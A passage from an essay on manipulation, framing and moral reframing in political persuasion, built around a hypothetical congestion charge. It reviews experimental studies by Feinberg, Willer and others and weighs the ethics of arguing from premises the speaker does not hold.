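Noggle's early account, like Claudia Mills's, depends on what the speaker thinks, so only the official who is hiding his real view manipulates anyone. Others, such as Jason Hanna, hold that manipulation depends on whether the listener's reason or state of mind is actually faulty, so the officials' private opinions about clean air can't determine which of them is manipulative. Michael Klenk thinks that manipulators are negligent because they use a method of influence without caring whether it reveals reasons to the listener. That would include the official who followed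 the poll. *Interpersonal Manipulation* grants that treating manipulation as trickery explains many standard cases, but says that this account "fails where it matters most".

Klenk's account fits political campaigns well, since a consultant who tests ten slogans may have no view about which gives voters a good reason. But all three audiences heard the same speech. If clean air deserves as much attention as the speech gave it, residents who heard the cynic have as good a reason to support the charge as those who heard the believer. Judging the listener's conclusion therefore requires a different standard from judging the speaker's character.

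### Whether a conclusion survives the other considerations

Under one such standard, a conclusion is sound if the listener would still hold it after hearing the considerations the speaker omitted. This resembles the definition of manipulation that Druckman takes from Zaller, which compares people's preferences with those they would have with the best available information. A resident who supports the charge after the clean-air speech, and would still support it after learning about the commuters, has lost nothing important by hearing only one side. If learning about them would turn her against the charge, her support depends on not knowing about them.

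The attraction of this standard is that nobody has to read the official's mind or find a neutral way of speaking. It can also be applied to evidence that already exists. In the survey about admitting Communist reporters, agreement was 37 percentage points higher when the question about American reporters came first. If the two groups were otherwise alike, at least 37 people in every 100 held a view that would not have survived the thought of reciprocity. (Some of them may only have wanted to look fair to the interviewer.)

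A conclusion that fails may still have been reasonable when someone reached it. The resident who trusted a candid-sounding official would be foolish only if she ignored the commuters after learning about them.

A stubborn person can keep her opinion whatever she hears, so it isn't enough that a conclusion survives new considerations. The standard has to require that she consider what she hears and be able to say why it doesn't change her mind. Adding considerations also won't expose a bad one she already relies on. The resident who opposes the charge because its sponsor is an immigrant might go on opposing it however much she learns about traffic. Her conclusion should therefore also survive removing any consideration that shouldn't count.

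The obvious objection is that nobody can list everything the speaker omitted. The charge might affect shopkeepers, ambulances, rents and school runs, among other things. The number of considerations also depends on who counts them, since an opponent can present the cost to commuters as one problem or as separate problems for cleaners, nurses and cooks. Somebody has to decide what goes on the list, and that decision is itself a form of framing.

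This is a good reason not to treat any conclusion as final, but the standard is still useful for finding bad ones. If the news about the commuters would reverse a resident's view, she doesn't need a complete list of considerations to know that her view was fragile. She can begin with whatever the charge's opponents would say first, and with anything she would be annoyed to discover later. Each consideration that doesn't change her mind gives her a little more reason for confidence. Listing one cost under three names gives her no additional reason to oppose the charge if the same people pay the same money.

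Even a complete list would not be neutral, because it would have an order and some items would take up more space than others. Doctors who report both survival and mortality rates have to give one first. Some defenders of nudges, which are subtle influences that steer people's choices without coercion, argue that because some presentation is unavoidable, choosing one deliberately is not manipulative.

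The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with the example of a passenger on a subway train so crowded that he can't help bumping into people. Just as the door closes, he deliberately knocks a rival for a job off the train, which makes the rival late for his interview. Some bumping was inevitable, but that doesn't excuse the shove. Similarly, the official has to mention something first, but he doesn't have to put the commuters in the last paragraph in the hope that most readers will stop before then.

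The listener can guard against this by varying the order. Five considerations have 120 possible orders, which is too many to try, but going through the list backwards is a quick check. If she supports the charge in both directions, the order probably isn't responsible for her support. If she changes sides each time, her view isn't settled, and "I could go either way" is a more accurate conclusion than yes or no.

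However, some apparent effects of question order are not faults. Druckman describes Lacy's suggestion that people in the reporters survey may have had a stable but conditional opinion, such as that the United States should admit Communist reporters if Communist countries admit American ones. Asking about the American reporters first would then make people more likely to think of that condition.

There is a little evidence that hearing more considerations makes opinions harder to move. Price and Na found that Philadelphians who took part in a deliberation forum were significantly less susceptible to a later frame about mayoral control of schools. They found no such effect for a frame about cutting the city's wage tax, so fuller discussion does not reliably settle people's views.

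Sometimes there may be no settled view to find. Sher and McKenzie, in *Incomplete Preferences and Rational Framing Effects*, use Jean-Paul Sartre's case of a young man who must choose between looking after his mother and joining the fight against the Nazis. His duties as a son favour staying, his duties as a citizen favour fighting, and he may have no higher principle that ranks them. Like Bermúdez, they think he needs to be able to see the choice both ways, but they admit that the leading formal models of choice give no guidance on how to combine the two. If he knows all the facts and still leans towards whichever duty somebody last described, he may not be making a mistake, although he would be wrong to think that the last speaker had settled the matter.

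### When two accounts can both be fair

Suppose a children's clinic and a cleaners' union both send out leaflets about the charge. The clinic writes mostly about air, and the union writes mostly about the $5 a day. Both leaflets can be fair if their statements are true and their omissions don't lead readers to infer something false. The clinic can cover the cost to commuters in a single line. But if it omits that line and parents conclude that the charge costs poor people nothing, the leaflet has misled them, even if its paragraphs on asthma are accurate. More generally, each leaflet should include any fact that its writers have reason to expect would reverse many readers' conclusions.

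The writers should also have a reason for their emphasis that they would be willing to give their readers. "You have a child with asthma" and "we think the lowest paid should not bear this cost" are both such reasons, because reasonable people differ about how much each consideration should count. "This did best in our poll" is not, because it gives the reader no information about the charge.

Slothuus's two newspaper articles about Danish welfare cuts come fairly close to meeting these conditions, yet the two groups of readers still ended up on opposite sides, on average. Roughly fair accounts can therefore lead their audiences to different conclusions. Slothuus did not then give readers the other article, so nobody knows how many would have kept their opinions after reading both.

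How much a fair account has to include also depends on what else the audience will hear and what they expect of the speaker. People know that a union speaks for its members, and in a contested campaign they will probably get the clinic's leaflet in the same week. A patient who asks her doctor about an operation expects impartial advice and may never hear from anybody else, so a doctor who stresses the benefits also has to tell her about the risks.

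## Moral reframing and its effects on listeners

In moral reframing, a speaker argues for a position by appealing to the audience's values rather than the speaker's own, usually to persuade people who would otherwise oppose it. Matthew Feinberg and the sociologist Robb Willer, who did much of the early research, hoped it would help liberals and conservatives persuade each other where their usual moral arguments fail.

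The official could try moral reframing on drivers who dislike the congestion charge. He first finds out what they care about. Suppose they feel strongly that people should pay their own way and hardly think about air quality. He then looks for a concern of theirs that is relevant to the charge. Respect for authority wouldn't help him much, since they can respect the city council and still think the charge is a bad idea. Personal responsibility is relevant, so he builds his whole argument on it, as in his earlier message about drivers who delay everyone else.

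In the weighted-sum model, this differs from the clean-air speech. Suppose a driver gives personal responsibility a weight of 0.5, clean air 0.2 and the cost to poor commuters 0.3. She scores the charge +4 for clean air, −3 for cost and 0 for responsibility, because she has never connected the charge with responsibility. Her attitude is 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1, so she narrowly opposes it. If the official convinces her that the charge makes drivers pay their own way, and she raises its responsibility score to +2, her attitude rises to +0.9 without any change in her weights. He has persuaded her that the charge serves something she already valued, which is easier to imagine than persuading her to care more about clean air.

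### Moral foundations theory

To choose a value, a speaker needs some idea of what different people care about. Most researchers in this area take theirs from moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into five kinds, or foundations:

- Care: protecting others from suffering.
- Fairness: justice, equality and not cheating.
- Loyalty: standing by one's group.
- Authority: respect for leaders and tradition.
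- Purity: keeping what is clean or sacred from contamination.

Surveys find that liberals endorse care and fairness more strongly than conservatives do, while conservatives more strongly endorse loyalty, authority and sanctity. In *Moral reframing accuracy is enhanced through an educational intervention*, Selterman, Welker and Duong (2025) report that this pattern holds in many countries, but mention critics who think moral foundations theory reflects parochial American concerns.

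It is also unclear how well the questionnaires measure values. Selterman and colleagues quote an item about whether the world would be better if everyone made the same amount of money. A socialist and a libertarian would answer differently even if both cared deeply about fairness, so the item partly measures their politics. That overlap explains some of any link researchers find between fairness scores and political views.

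Different ways of scoring can also disagree. Feinberg and Willer once measured how much the same people valued fairness in two ways. A score based on ratings had a correlation of −0.53 with conservatism, while a score based on how people ranked the five foundations had a correlation of only −0.24. (A correlation of −1 would mean that one could predict either from the other exactly, and 0 that they were unrelated.)

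Differences between groups are also easy to misread. A typical conservative may value purity more than a typical liberal does but still value care most. Someone who hears that "conservatives care about purity" and writes to a conservative neighbour about contamination may be appealing to the neighbour's third or fourth priority.

### The experiments of 2013 and 2015

In 2013, Feinberg and Willer examined opinion pieces and video advertisements that favoured environmental protection, and found that their moral arguments mostly appealed to liberal concerns. They then wrote a message about purity that described a contaminated environment in need of cleaning, and paired it with images of disgusting pollution. Conservatives who saw it supported environmental legislation more than those who saw a message about harm or a neutral message.

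In *Willingness to Use Moral Reframing*, Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla (2024) summarise the result as the purity message bringing conservatives' attitudes level with those of liberals. Selterman and colleagues say that the difference between the two groups was no longer statistically significant. The second description is safer because a study can fail to detect a gap that is still there.

Feinberg and Willer followed this with six studies in 2015, two of which tested whether people reframe without being told to. In one, 93 liberals wrote a short argument to persuade conservatives to support same-sex marriage, and a successful argument could win them $50. 9% appealed to conservative values and 74% to liberal ones. About a third contradicted conservative values outright, for example by telling readers that their religion should play no part in the law. In the other, 84 conservatives tried to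 persuade liberals that English should be the official language of the United States, and 8% appealed to liberal values.

People recognise a reframed argument more easily than they think of one. When Feinberg and Willer showed people two ready-made arguments, 64% of liberals and 85% of conservatives picked the reframed one as more likely to persuade the other side, although some of them would still not have used it. Training may also help. Selterman and colleagues randomly assigned students to take an online course on moral differences or to wait for it, and those who had taken it were better at identifying reframed arguments. However, two of the three researchers work for the institute that produces the course, and the study did not test whether the students could persuade anyone.

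The other four studies tested whether reframing persuades. Each had between 258 and 306 participants, who read a short opinion article and then rated their support for the position on a five-point scale.

| Position | Comparison article | Reframed article | Audience | Difference in support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal health care | Fairness: health coverage is a right | Purity: uninsured people mean more infected and diseased Americans | Conservatives | 0.38 for Obamacare, 0.26 for universal health care |
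| High military spending | Loyalty and authority: the military unifies the nation | Fairness: the military helps disadvantaged people escape poverty | Liberals | 0.52 |
| Same-sex marriage | Fairness: all citizens deserve equal treatment | Loyalty: same-sex couples are proud, patriotic Americans | Conservatives | 0.58 |
| English as the official language | Neutral: the history of wearing ties | Fairness: immigrants who learn English face less discrimination | Liberals | 0.42 |

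All of these differences except the 0.26 were statistically significant. The significant ones were roughly a tenth to a seventh of the scale's range, which is fairly large for a single article of about 300 words.

However, the "conservatives" in these results were not very conservative. Feinberg and Willer estimated the effect for a person one standard deviation to the right of their average participant, and their participants leaned left. On a scale where 4 meant moderate and 7 very conservative, that person scored about 4.7 in the health care study and 4.9 in the marriage study. The corresponding liberals, at about 1.9, were much further from the centre. The experiments therefore show that reframing can sway convinced liberals and people slightly right of centre, but they provide less evidence about convinced conservatives.

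The marriage study also included a neutral article about the history of skiing, to check whether the fairness article had simply annoyed conservatives and lowered their support for same-sex marriage. Conservatives who read about fairness supported it about as much as those who read about skiing, and those who read about loyalty supported it more than either group. This suggests that reframing the argument increased support, while the usual fairness argument seems to have had no effect.

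### Arguments against Trump and Clinton

Moral reframing can also turn people against a candidate they would normally support. Völkel and Feinberg (2016), in *Morally Reframed Arguments Can Affect Support for Political Candidates*, tested this about ten weeks before the 2016 American presidential election. (The published version appeared in 2018.)

In their first study, 397 people read one of two messages against Donald Trump. The loyalty message said that he "has repeatedly behaved disloyally towards our country to serve his own interests" and that he dodged the draft during the Vietnam War. The fairness message said that he discriminated against Muslims. On a scale from 0 to 100, conservatives who read the loyalty message rated their likelihood of voting for him 19 points lower than those who read the fairness message. They also felt about 14 points colder towards him. Moderates and liberals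 responded about equally to both messages.

A second study, with 392 people, used messages against Hillary Clinton. This time, liberals who read the fairness message supported her less than those who read the loyalty message.

The 19-point gap is large, but the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6 to 32 points. The Trump study also had no neutral message, so some of the gap could have come from conservatives becoming more supportive of Trump after reading about discrimination. The two messages made different accusations, so, as in many emphasis experiments, the facts may have mattered as much as the frame.

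### Field tests and failures

People who read an article for a researcher pay unusually close attention. A harder test took place on doorsteps in northern New England, where 52 canvassers for Planned Parenthood, which provides abortions and campaigns for abortion rights, talked to 1,034 voters. Each canvasser listened for the values a voter expressed and then argued for abortion rights in terms of those values, so the canvasser didn't have to guess them from the voter's politics.

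Kalla and colleagues ran the experiment and report in *Personalizing Moral Reframing in Interpersonal Conversation* that they found large effects on voters' interest in taking action and "some evidence of changes in policy attitudes". An earlier study had found that long conversations of this kind did not change views on abortion. Selterman and colleagues describe the newer experiment more confidently, saying that voters who heard a reframed message expressed significantly more support for abortion rights than those who heard a standard one. Kalla and colleagues' more cautious wording is the better guide. The experiment is good evidence that such conversations can increase interest in taking action, but weaker evidence that they change views on abortion.

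Some evidence suggests that the effects last. Kidwell and colleagues found in 2013 that appeals to loyalty, authority and purity made conservatives more likely to recycle, and that the effect persisted over 14 weeks. Kaplan and colleagues found that reframed videos about face masks weakened American conservatives' anti-mask beliefs for at least a week.

Other studies of moral reframing have found weak or null effects. Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla list five such papers, published between 2014 and 2024, and Selterman and colleagues add a sixth from 2018. In the earliest, by Day and colleagues, reframed messages influenced conservatives in only some of the studies and did not influence liberals. In their review, Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla contrast one of the most recent papers, by Luttrell and Trentadue, with the favourable result on masks.

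Feinberg and Willer think some of these failures happened because the messages didn't stir the right moral emotions or didn't sound right to readers. This is plausible for Day and colleagues, whose messages were only a sentence long, compared with 260 to 350 words for Feinberg and Willer's articles. But the explanation would fit almost any null result, because one can always say afterwards that an unpersuasive message didn't sound right. To test it, researchers would have to rate the messages in advance and predict which would fail. Feinberg and Willer did have people check beforehand that each article expressed the intended foundation, but an article can express purity clearly without moving its readers.

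### Tests from 2025 and 2026

By far the largest test is a megastudy, an experiment that compares many interventions on the same outcomes. *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 ways of encouraging 31,324 Americans to campaign for action on climate change. Feinberg and Willer helped design one, a message that called America's natural monuments sacred and said pollution was tainting them. Participants who saw it also wrote about whether the country's natural world should be kept pure.

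The message was among the most effective of the 17 interventions. It raised financial advocacy, which combined donating to environmental groups with a commitment to leave banks that fund fossil fuels, by 6 percentage points compared with no intervention (d = 0.21). Real donations rose by 7% of the maximum that people could give. The message raised financial advocacy by 7 points among Republicans, while most of the other interventions had little effect on them. These results are impressive given that political framing had negligible effects on behaviour in Amsalem and Zoizner's meta-analysis.

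The study is less informative about reframing itself, because nobody in the control group read anything about the climate. It shows that a purity message works better than no climate message, but not that it works better than the same appeal framed around harm, which is the comparison needed to test reframing. The researchers also couldn't tell whether the effects lasted, since only a quarter of participants answered a survey two weeks later.

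*Red, blue, and morally alike* (Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) questions the usual practice of inferring a person's top moral value from their politics. In three experiments with 3,455 people, the researchers instead matched climate messages to each person's own top value. Most liberals and most conservatives had the same one, care and compassion. Matched messages modestly improved outcomes such as concern about the climate and support for climate policies across the political spectrum. When the researchers got someone's top value wrong, the message backfired among moderates and conservatives.

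This result may still be consistent with the megastudy, where appeals to purity did well with Republicans, because a message that doesn't appeal to a person's top value may appeal to something else she cares about. But a campaigner who assumes that every conservative cares most about purity will usually be wrong, and Reinero and colleagues' evidence suggests that the mistake can lose her support. Their paper is a preprint and hasn't yet been through formal peer review.

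*Can moral framing reduce climate change polarization?* reports a survey experiment with 3,868 people in Norway. People who emphasised care and equality agreed with every appeal for climate action, whatever its moral framing. People who emphasised loyalty, authority and purity tended to disagree with all the appeals except one, about national interests and respect for local communities. That appeal narrowed the gap between the two groups, but reading it did not change people's broader attitudes to climate change. They seem to have liked the argument without moving towards the position it supported. A study that measured only whether people found the message convincing would have missed this.

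### Why it works when it works

Feinberg and Willer attribute the effect to value match, meaning that people come to see the position as serving something they care about. In the military study, liberals who read the fairness article were more likely to agree that the military reduces inequality, and this change statistically accounted for some of their extra support for military spending. In the marriage study, conservatives said the loyalty article resonated with their values more than the fairness article did, and this also seemed to account for part of the effect.

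Participants gave these ratings only after reading, as in Slothuus's Danish experiment, so their new opinions may have caused the ratings rather than resulted from them. The study of official English avoids this problem because participants reported their values before reading. The fairness article raised support by 0.48 points among people who valued fairness highly and had no clear effect among those who valued it less, as value match predicts. However, the people who valued fairness most had also been the most opposed to official English, so they had more room to change their minds.

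In the marriage study, which argument worked better depended on the audience. Conservatives responded better to the loyalty argument, by 0.58 points, and liberals responded better to the fairness argument, by 0.44 points. This counts against the rival explanation that the reframed argument was simply better, because it would then have worked better in both groups.

In the military study, liberals found the fairness article much more persuasive than the loyalty article, as expected, but conservatives found them about equally persuasive. If persuasion depended only on matching values, conservatives should have found the loyalty article more persuasive. The fairness article may have been stronger overall, with an additional appeal to liberals. The megastudy also gives reason to doubt that matching values explains the whole effect. The purity message moved Republicans by 7 points and the sample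 as a whole by 6, so people who weren't Republicans must have responded nearly as strongly.

Reinero and colleagues' experiments come closest to testing value match, because they measured each person's values. But most people put care first, so most of the matched messages were presumably about care. If arguments from care work better on everyone, that could explain some of the apparent benefit of matching.

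Surprise might also make a reframed argument more persuasive. People often hear the same arguments for military spending, so a new one may get their attention. Feinberg and Willer asked participants how original each article was, and originality seemed to explain part of the effect on liberals. It no longer explained any of the effect once the analysis also accounted for whether participants thought the military promoted fairness. This is some evidence that surprise at the argument doesn't explain the effect, but it doesn't rule out surprise at the person making the argument.

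The remaining candidate is perceived shared identity. A speaker who talks about loyalty may sound like a conservative, and conservatives may therefore trust her. ScienceBlog reports a study led by Kristin Hurst in which a message about moving away from fossil fuels worked especially well when participants were told that it came from a conservative. This fits Hartman and Weber's finding that a frame is more effective when the audience shares an identity with its source. But a conservative who argues against fossil fuels is also surprising, so surprise could explain the result too. Testing a liberal speaker would help distinguish the two explanations. An appeal to purity should work best from a liberal environmentalist if surprise matters, and worst if shared identity matters.

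Another way to study the source's role is to remove the outside speaker. Hurst and Hurst (2026), in *Moral perspective-taking can reduce polarization around climate policy in the United States*, combined moral framing with having people write arguments against their own position. Across four online studies, this moderated people's views on a divisive environmental topic. Because participants wrote the arguments themselves, they couldn't be surprised by a speaker or mistake one for an ally, so neither seems necessary for the effect. This is only indirect support for value match, though, because writing against one's own side might moderate one's views even without moral framing.

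The evidence favours value match as part of the explanation, mainly because the same arguments ranked differently with different audiences in the marriage study. It is much less clear how large a part it plays, and none of these experiments varies the speaker, the value and the quality of the argument separately.

### Stronger convictions and less compromise

Kodapanakkal, Brandt and colleagues (2022), in *Moral frames are persuasive and moralize attitudes*, suspected that a moral argument would make an issue feel more like a matter of right and wrong, as well as changing the listener's position. Psychologists call this effect moralisation. Moralisation could undermine one of the main hopes for moral reframing, since people with strong moral convictions about an issue are less willing to compromise on it.

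Three experiments with American adults compared moral and practical arguments against new technologies. The first, with 2,151 people, was about crime surveillance, and the others, with 1,590 and 1,015 people, were about algorithms that help companies hire staff. Some participants read a moral argument, for instance that a hiring algorithm is biased and harmful. Others read a practical argument that the technology is expensive and inefficient, and a control group read only a neutral description.

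The moral and practical arguments were about equally persuasive, each increasing opposition to the technology by d = 0.42 to 0.78 compared with the control group. Participants also rated how closely their position was connected to their core moral beliefs. The moral arguments strengthened that connection in all three experiments, by d = 0.16 to 0.55, whereas the practical arguments weakened it by d = 0.10 to 0.20. The smallest reduction, in the first experiment, was not statistically significant.

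The third experiment also measured willingness to compromise. Participants imagined two candidates for mayor who agreed with them about the algorithm, only one of whom would make concessions. Those who had read the moral argument supported the uncompromising candidate more than either of the other groups did.

Participants also played a game for real money. The researchers told each participant that her partner held the opposite view of the algorithm. Both players had to choose one of six policies, ranging from full use of the technology to none, and would reach a deal only if they chose the same one. A policy closer to the partner's view gave the partner more of the payoff. People who had read the moral argument offered less than the control group did (d = 0.16).

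These effects on compromise are small, and only one of the three experiments measured them. They also may not carry over to moral reframing. Kodapanakkal and colleagues assigned the moral arguments at random, without matching them to each reader's values. The technologies were fairly new, so many participants may have had no moral view of them beforehand. Reframing is usually aimed at people who already see an issue such as abortion or same-sex marriage in moral terms, and their convictions may have less room to strengthen. But an argument from a reader's deepest values might moralise her attitude more than a randomly chosen one. Testing this would require an experiment that compares matched and unmatched arguments.

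Whether moralisation is a drawback depends on what the speaker needs. If the city is about to hold a referendum, the official may be glad of supporters who see paying for the delay they cause as a moral duty. If the council is likely to settle on 3 dollars instead of 5, those supporters could become an obstacle. He might then prefer arguments about shorter journeys and lower costs, since practical arguments persuaded participants just as well in Kodapanakkal and colleagues' study. But such arguments probably wouldn't make residents more flexible than they already are. In the game, people who had read about costs were no more willing to compromise than people who had read no argument.

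## Whether a reframed argument still supports the original position

The official has been choosing moral arguments by how many residents they win over and how flexible those residents remain. He also needs to know what the residents now support. Two people can back "the congestion charge" but want different things, because each fills in the details to fit her own reason for backing it.

A reframed message can keep or change the policy, the reason for it, and its scope or strength. The policy is what the speaker wants done, in this case the charge. The reason is why he says it should be done. Scope is the range of people and situations the policy covers, and strength is how far it goes and how firmly he recommends it. Moral reframing deliberately changes the reason. The new argument can favour something other than the original policy, even when the policy's name stays the same, though people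 who use moral reframing tend to assume that only the reason has changed.

One way to check is to work out what a resident would want the city to do if she accepted the new reason, had no other, and knew about the traffic but not the charge. If she would want something much like the charge, the new reason supports the original position.

### Two arguments for the congestion charge

The principle that users should pay for what they use supports congestion pricing fairly well. A driver at rush hour takes up road space that other people want and pays nothing for it, so someone who holds this principle would probably want drivers to be charged for that space when it is scarce. A ban on lorries wouldn't satisfy them, because cars would still use the road for free.

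"Protect the historic centre" supports the charge much less well. Suppose lorries make up 10% of central traffic but cause 70% of the damage that traffic does to old buildings, and the charge reduces traffic from every kind of vehicle by 20%. The charge then prevents 20% of the damage, while a lorry ban prevents 70% and costs commuters nothing. The ban cuts traffic by only 10%, half as much as the charge, but this argument gives the resident no reason to care about traffic.

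She may still tell a pollster that she supports the charge, since it is better for the buildings than doing nothing, but her support could end as soon as somebody proposes the ban. This is position drift, in which a listener starts with the speaker's policy, reasons sensibly from his premise, and ends up wanting a different policy.

The reasons also lead to different versions of the charge itself.

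| | Cleaner air | Users should pay | Historic centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric cars | Exempt them or charge them less | Charge them the same | No clear answer |
| Discount for poor drivers | Fine if it adds few cars | Hard to justify | No clear answer |
| Likely rival to the charge | A ban on the dirtiest vehicles | A fee on every busy road | A lorry ban |
| What would end her support | Most cars become electric | The roads empty | Lorries leave the centre |

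Another policy could also clean the air, so the official's usual argument doesn't support only the charge either. It would be unfair to hold a reframed argument to a higher standard than the argument it replaces.

### Messages from published experiments

The purity message about the environment changed the problems described as well as the moral value it appealed to. Feinberg and Willer (2013), in *The moral roots of environmental attitudes*, illustrated it with pictures of a cloud of pollution over a city, a person drinking contaminated water and a forest full of garbage. Their harm message came with pictures of tree stumps, a barren coral reef and land cracked by drought. Someone who wants a pure environment has a strong reason to clean up smog, water and litter, but less reason to worry about a neatly felled forest. Carbon dioxide hardly fits the idea of contamination, because it is invisible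 and doesn't make anything dirty.

Most of the survey questions were too general to reveal such a difference. Participants rated statements such as "It is important to protect the environment", which someone who wants less litter and someone who wants a carbon tax can both accept. The questions about global warming were more specific, and the purity message raised conservatives' belief in it by 0.64 points compared with the harm message. This was about as much as it raised their general concern for the environment (0.60), so readers did apply the message to more than litter.

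After the purity message, the gap between liberals and conservatives was no longer significant on general attitudes or legislation, but it remained on global warming. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that, compared with a neutral message, the purity message shrank the gap by about nine-tenths on general attitudes and by about half on warming. We would expect this if contamination is a weaker reason to believe in warming, although the researchers didn't test whether the two reductions differed. A dirty river is not evidence that humans are heating the planet, so readers who changed their minds about warming may have been responding to something else, such as more positive feelings towards environmentalists.

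The patriotic argument for same-sex marriage has a narrower premise than the usual argument. It described same-sex couples as "proud and patriotic Americans" who contribute to the economy and society, according to Stanford News' *New research shows how to make effective political arguments, Stanford sociologist says* (2015). Read strictly, that supports marriage only for couples who have earned it. It leaves out couples who are unemployed, critical of their country or not American, although a man and a woman don't have to prove their patriotism to marry.

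The patriotic message may still have been an argument for equal rights. In an interview with the online magazine Reasons to be Cheerful, Willer paraphrased it as ending with the claim that gay Americans deserve the same rights, and he admitted that it wasn't very different from an argument about equality. Perhaps patriotism was never meant as a condition for marrying. It may have helped conservative readers see gay couples as fellow citizens, and their own belief in equal rights for citizens then led them to support same-sex marriage. The law also limits how much the reframing can change the position, since a statute that lets all couples marry applies to unpatriotic couples too, whatever its supporters' reasons.

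Reframing an argument about a military budget leaves much more room for the conclusion to change. The equality argument, as Willer describes it, was that poor people and minorities can compete in the armed forces on a level playing field and gain the means to go to college. This supports spending on recruits, training and tuition. It gives no reason to buy a submarine, and it might favour spending that money on civilian scholarships instead. The comparison message, about America's position as a superpower, gives a reason to buy the submarine but not to fund tuition. Liberals who accepted the first argument and conservatives who accepted the second could agree that the budget should stay high but disagree about nearly everything it should fund. The researchers asked only about the overall level of spending.

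### Offering a reason one does not hold

Suppose the official privately cares only about the air. May he still tell drivers that people should pay for what they use?

If he thinks the principle is sound but less important than clean air, he is leaving out his main reason without asserting anything he doubts. If he thinks the principle is worthless, he is asking drivers to rely on something he wouldn't rely on himself. He might also accept a principle but doubt that it supports the charge, for example if he praises the charge for protecting old buildings while knowing that a lorry ban would protect them better. This is probably worst for the listener, because she can judge her own values at least as well as he can but knows less than he does about how lorries affect the buildings.

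Listeners may also assume that a speaker shares the values he appeals to. The lecture notes *The Puzzle of Moral Foundations Theory* report that in Hurst's experiment on fossil fuels, a message with conservative values rarely changed conservatives' attitudes when the researchers attributed it to a liberal. Fielding and colleagues varied only the source of a message about a carbon tax and found that the source affected support. They conjectured that conservatives in earlier reframing studies had presumed a Republican was speaking. The notes rightly treat this as unproven, but if it is correct, part of the persuasion depended on a mistake about the speaker.

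Such a mistake matters more in an election. Researchers described a fictional Democratic presidential candidate whose progressive economic policies rested on either conservative or liberal values. In Stanford News' *In political messaging, values can be more persuasive than policies*, Willer says that the candidate's values influenced support for him more than his policies did. Voters can reasonably give values this weight, because a president makes many decisions that no manifesto covers, and his values are a clue to how he will make them. A candidate who only professes his audience's values misleads voters about how he would make those decisions.

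In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997), the philosopher John Rawls described an honest way to argue from premises one doesn't hold, which he called reasoning from conjecture. The speaker starts from what he believes are the listener's basic religious or moral convictions and tries to show her that, despite what she may think, they allow her to accept a reasonable political view. For example, a secular citizen might try to show a believer that her faith gives her grounds for religious toleration. Rawls insisted that the speaker be sincere and not manipulative, explain what he is doing, and say openly that he does not assert the premises himself.

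Rawls was concerned with the basic terms on which citizens live together, but the official can use his method to argue for a traffic charge. He would tell drivers that his own reason is cleaner air, that they seem to care more about people paying their way, and that he thinks their principle supports the charge too. A driver who hears this won't assume he shares her priorities. She can correct him if he has misunderstood her, and she can ask where their reasons would lead to different charges. But his candour doesn't improve the argument. If he openly offers residents the protection of the historic centre as a reason for the charge, that reason still supports a lorry ban better.

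Campaigners may object that candour loses votes, and studies of message sources suggest that it could. The objection is weak if votes are lost only because listeners no longer mistake an opponent for an ally. But people also reject good arguments because of who makes them. Feinberg and Willer (2019), in *Moral reframing*, expect that liberals would reject even a fairness-based case for military spending if it came from Donald Trump. Candour can therefore make some listeners worse at judging an argument. That is a real drawback, but a speaker who avoids it by posing as an ally decides for listeners how far to trust him.

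An outsider who tells believers what their faith implies can also seem presumptuous. He may well get it wrong, so he has good reason to present the argument as a conjecture and let them answer. Some speakers, such as a union writing a leaflet, have less to disclose, because readers are unlikely to take each argument as a statement of the writer's own faith.

Feinberg and Willer judge reframing mainly by its purpose. They note that the Third Reich used arguments from purity, loyalty and authority, and that Stalin's regime used arguments from fairness, and they conclude that the technique "can be no more moral than the ends to which it is put". But a good end isn't enough to justify reframing. If the official has misled a resident about lorries, she has a complaint even if the charge turns out well, and she will keep using the reason he gave her after the city has adopted the charge.

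### Agreeing on a policy for different reasons

Even if everybody is candid, people who support a law for different reasons may not really agree. Willer defends this kind of agreement. He told Reasons to be Cheerful that in a country as diverse as the United States, people have to be comfortable "agreeing to do things for different reasons", and that anyone who insists on shared reasons will wait a long time for a coalition.

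Philosophers have a similar debate about public reason, the reasons citizens owe one another when they make laws that bind everybody. Rawls thought that people with different religions and philosophies could each endorse the same principles of justice from within their own outlook, which he called an overlapping consensus. But on fundamental political questions, he also wanted them to be able to offer reasons that others could reasonably be expected to accept. Gerald Gaus and Kevin Vallier (2009), in *The Roles of Religious Conviction in a Publicly Justified Polity*, defend a looser view called convergence, which holds that a law can be justified to everyone if each person has a good enough reason of their own, even if no two people have the same reason.

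In *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011), Jonathan Quong objects to convergence partly on grounds of sincerity. If the official thinks the drivers' principle is no good reason for the charge, it is hard to see how he can sincerely tell them the charge is justified to them. A defender of convergence can reply that people who start from different experiences and convictions may reasonably believe things that others reject. The official might think paying one's way is overrated and still think that a driver who has thought about it and believes in it would be reasonable to act on it.

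This reply seems right for a single vote on a fixed proposal, because each resident can check that proposal against her own values. It is less reassuring once the council starts to amend the proposal. Suppose 60% of residents support the charge, 35% because it would improve the air and 25% because users should pay, and the other 40% oppose it. If the council then adds a discount for poor drivers and the second group stops supporting the charge, support falls to 35%. People who share a reason can also disagree about an amendment, but they at least agree on what it should achieve.

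### How speakers feel about borrowing values

Speakers also have qualms about using their opponents' values. Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla, at the University of Kent, asked 249 American liberals who were concerned about the environment to imagine running a non-profit's workshop for local people who were more conservative and less concerned. Participants chose between two opening messages of similar length, one with liberal wording and values and one with conservative wording and values.

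Most participants (73%) chose the conservative message. They then rated, on seven-point scales, how much they had based their choice on effectiveness and how much on staying true to their own beliefs. Each extra point for effectiveness multiplied the odds of choosing the liberal message by 0.61, and each extra point for staying true to their beliefs multiplied them by 1.53. For someone with a 27% chance of choosing the liberal message, one extra point would change that chance to about 18% or 36%, respectively. How strongly people identified with environmentalists made no clear difference.

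Participants also rated how they felt about using each message. Those who chose the conservative message rated their positive feelings, such as sincerity and comfort, at 3.09 out of 5 for that message and 3.27 for the liberal one. Those who chose the liberal message gave it 3.75 and the conservative one 3.17. Both groups rated negative feelings, such as dishonesty, near the bottom of the scale. So most of these liberals were willing to use conservative values and felt only slightly less positive about doing so, while the minority who refused felt a larger difference between the two messages.

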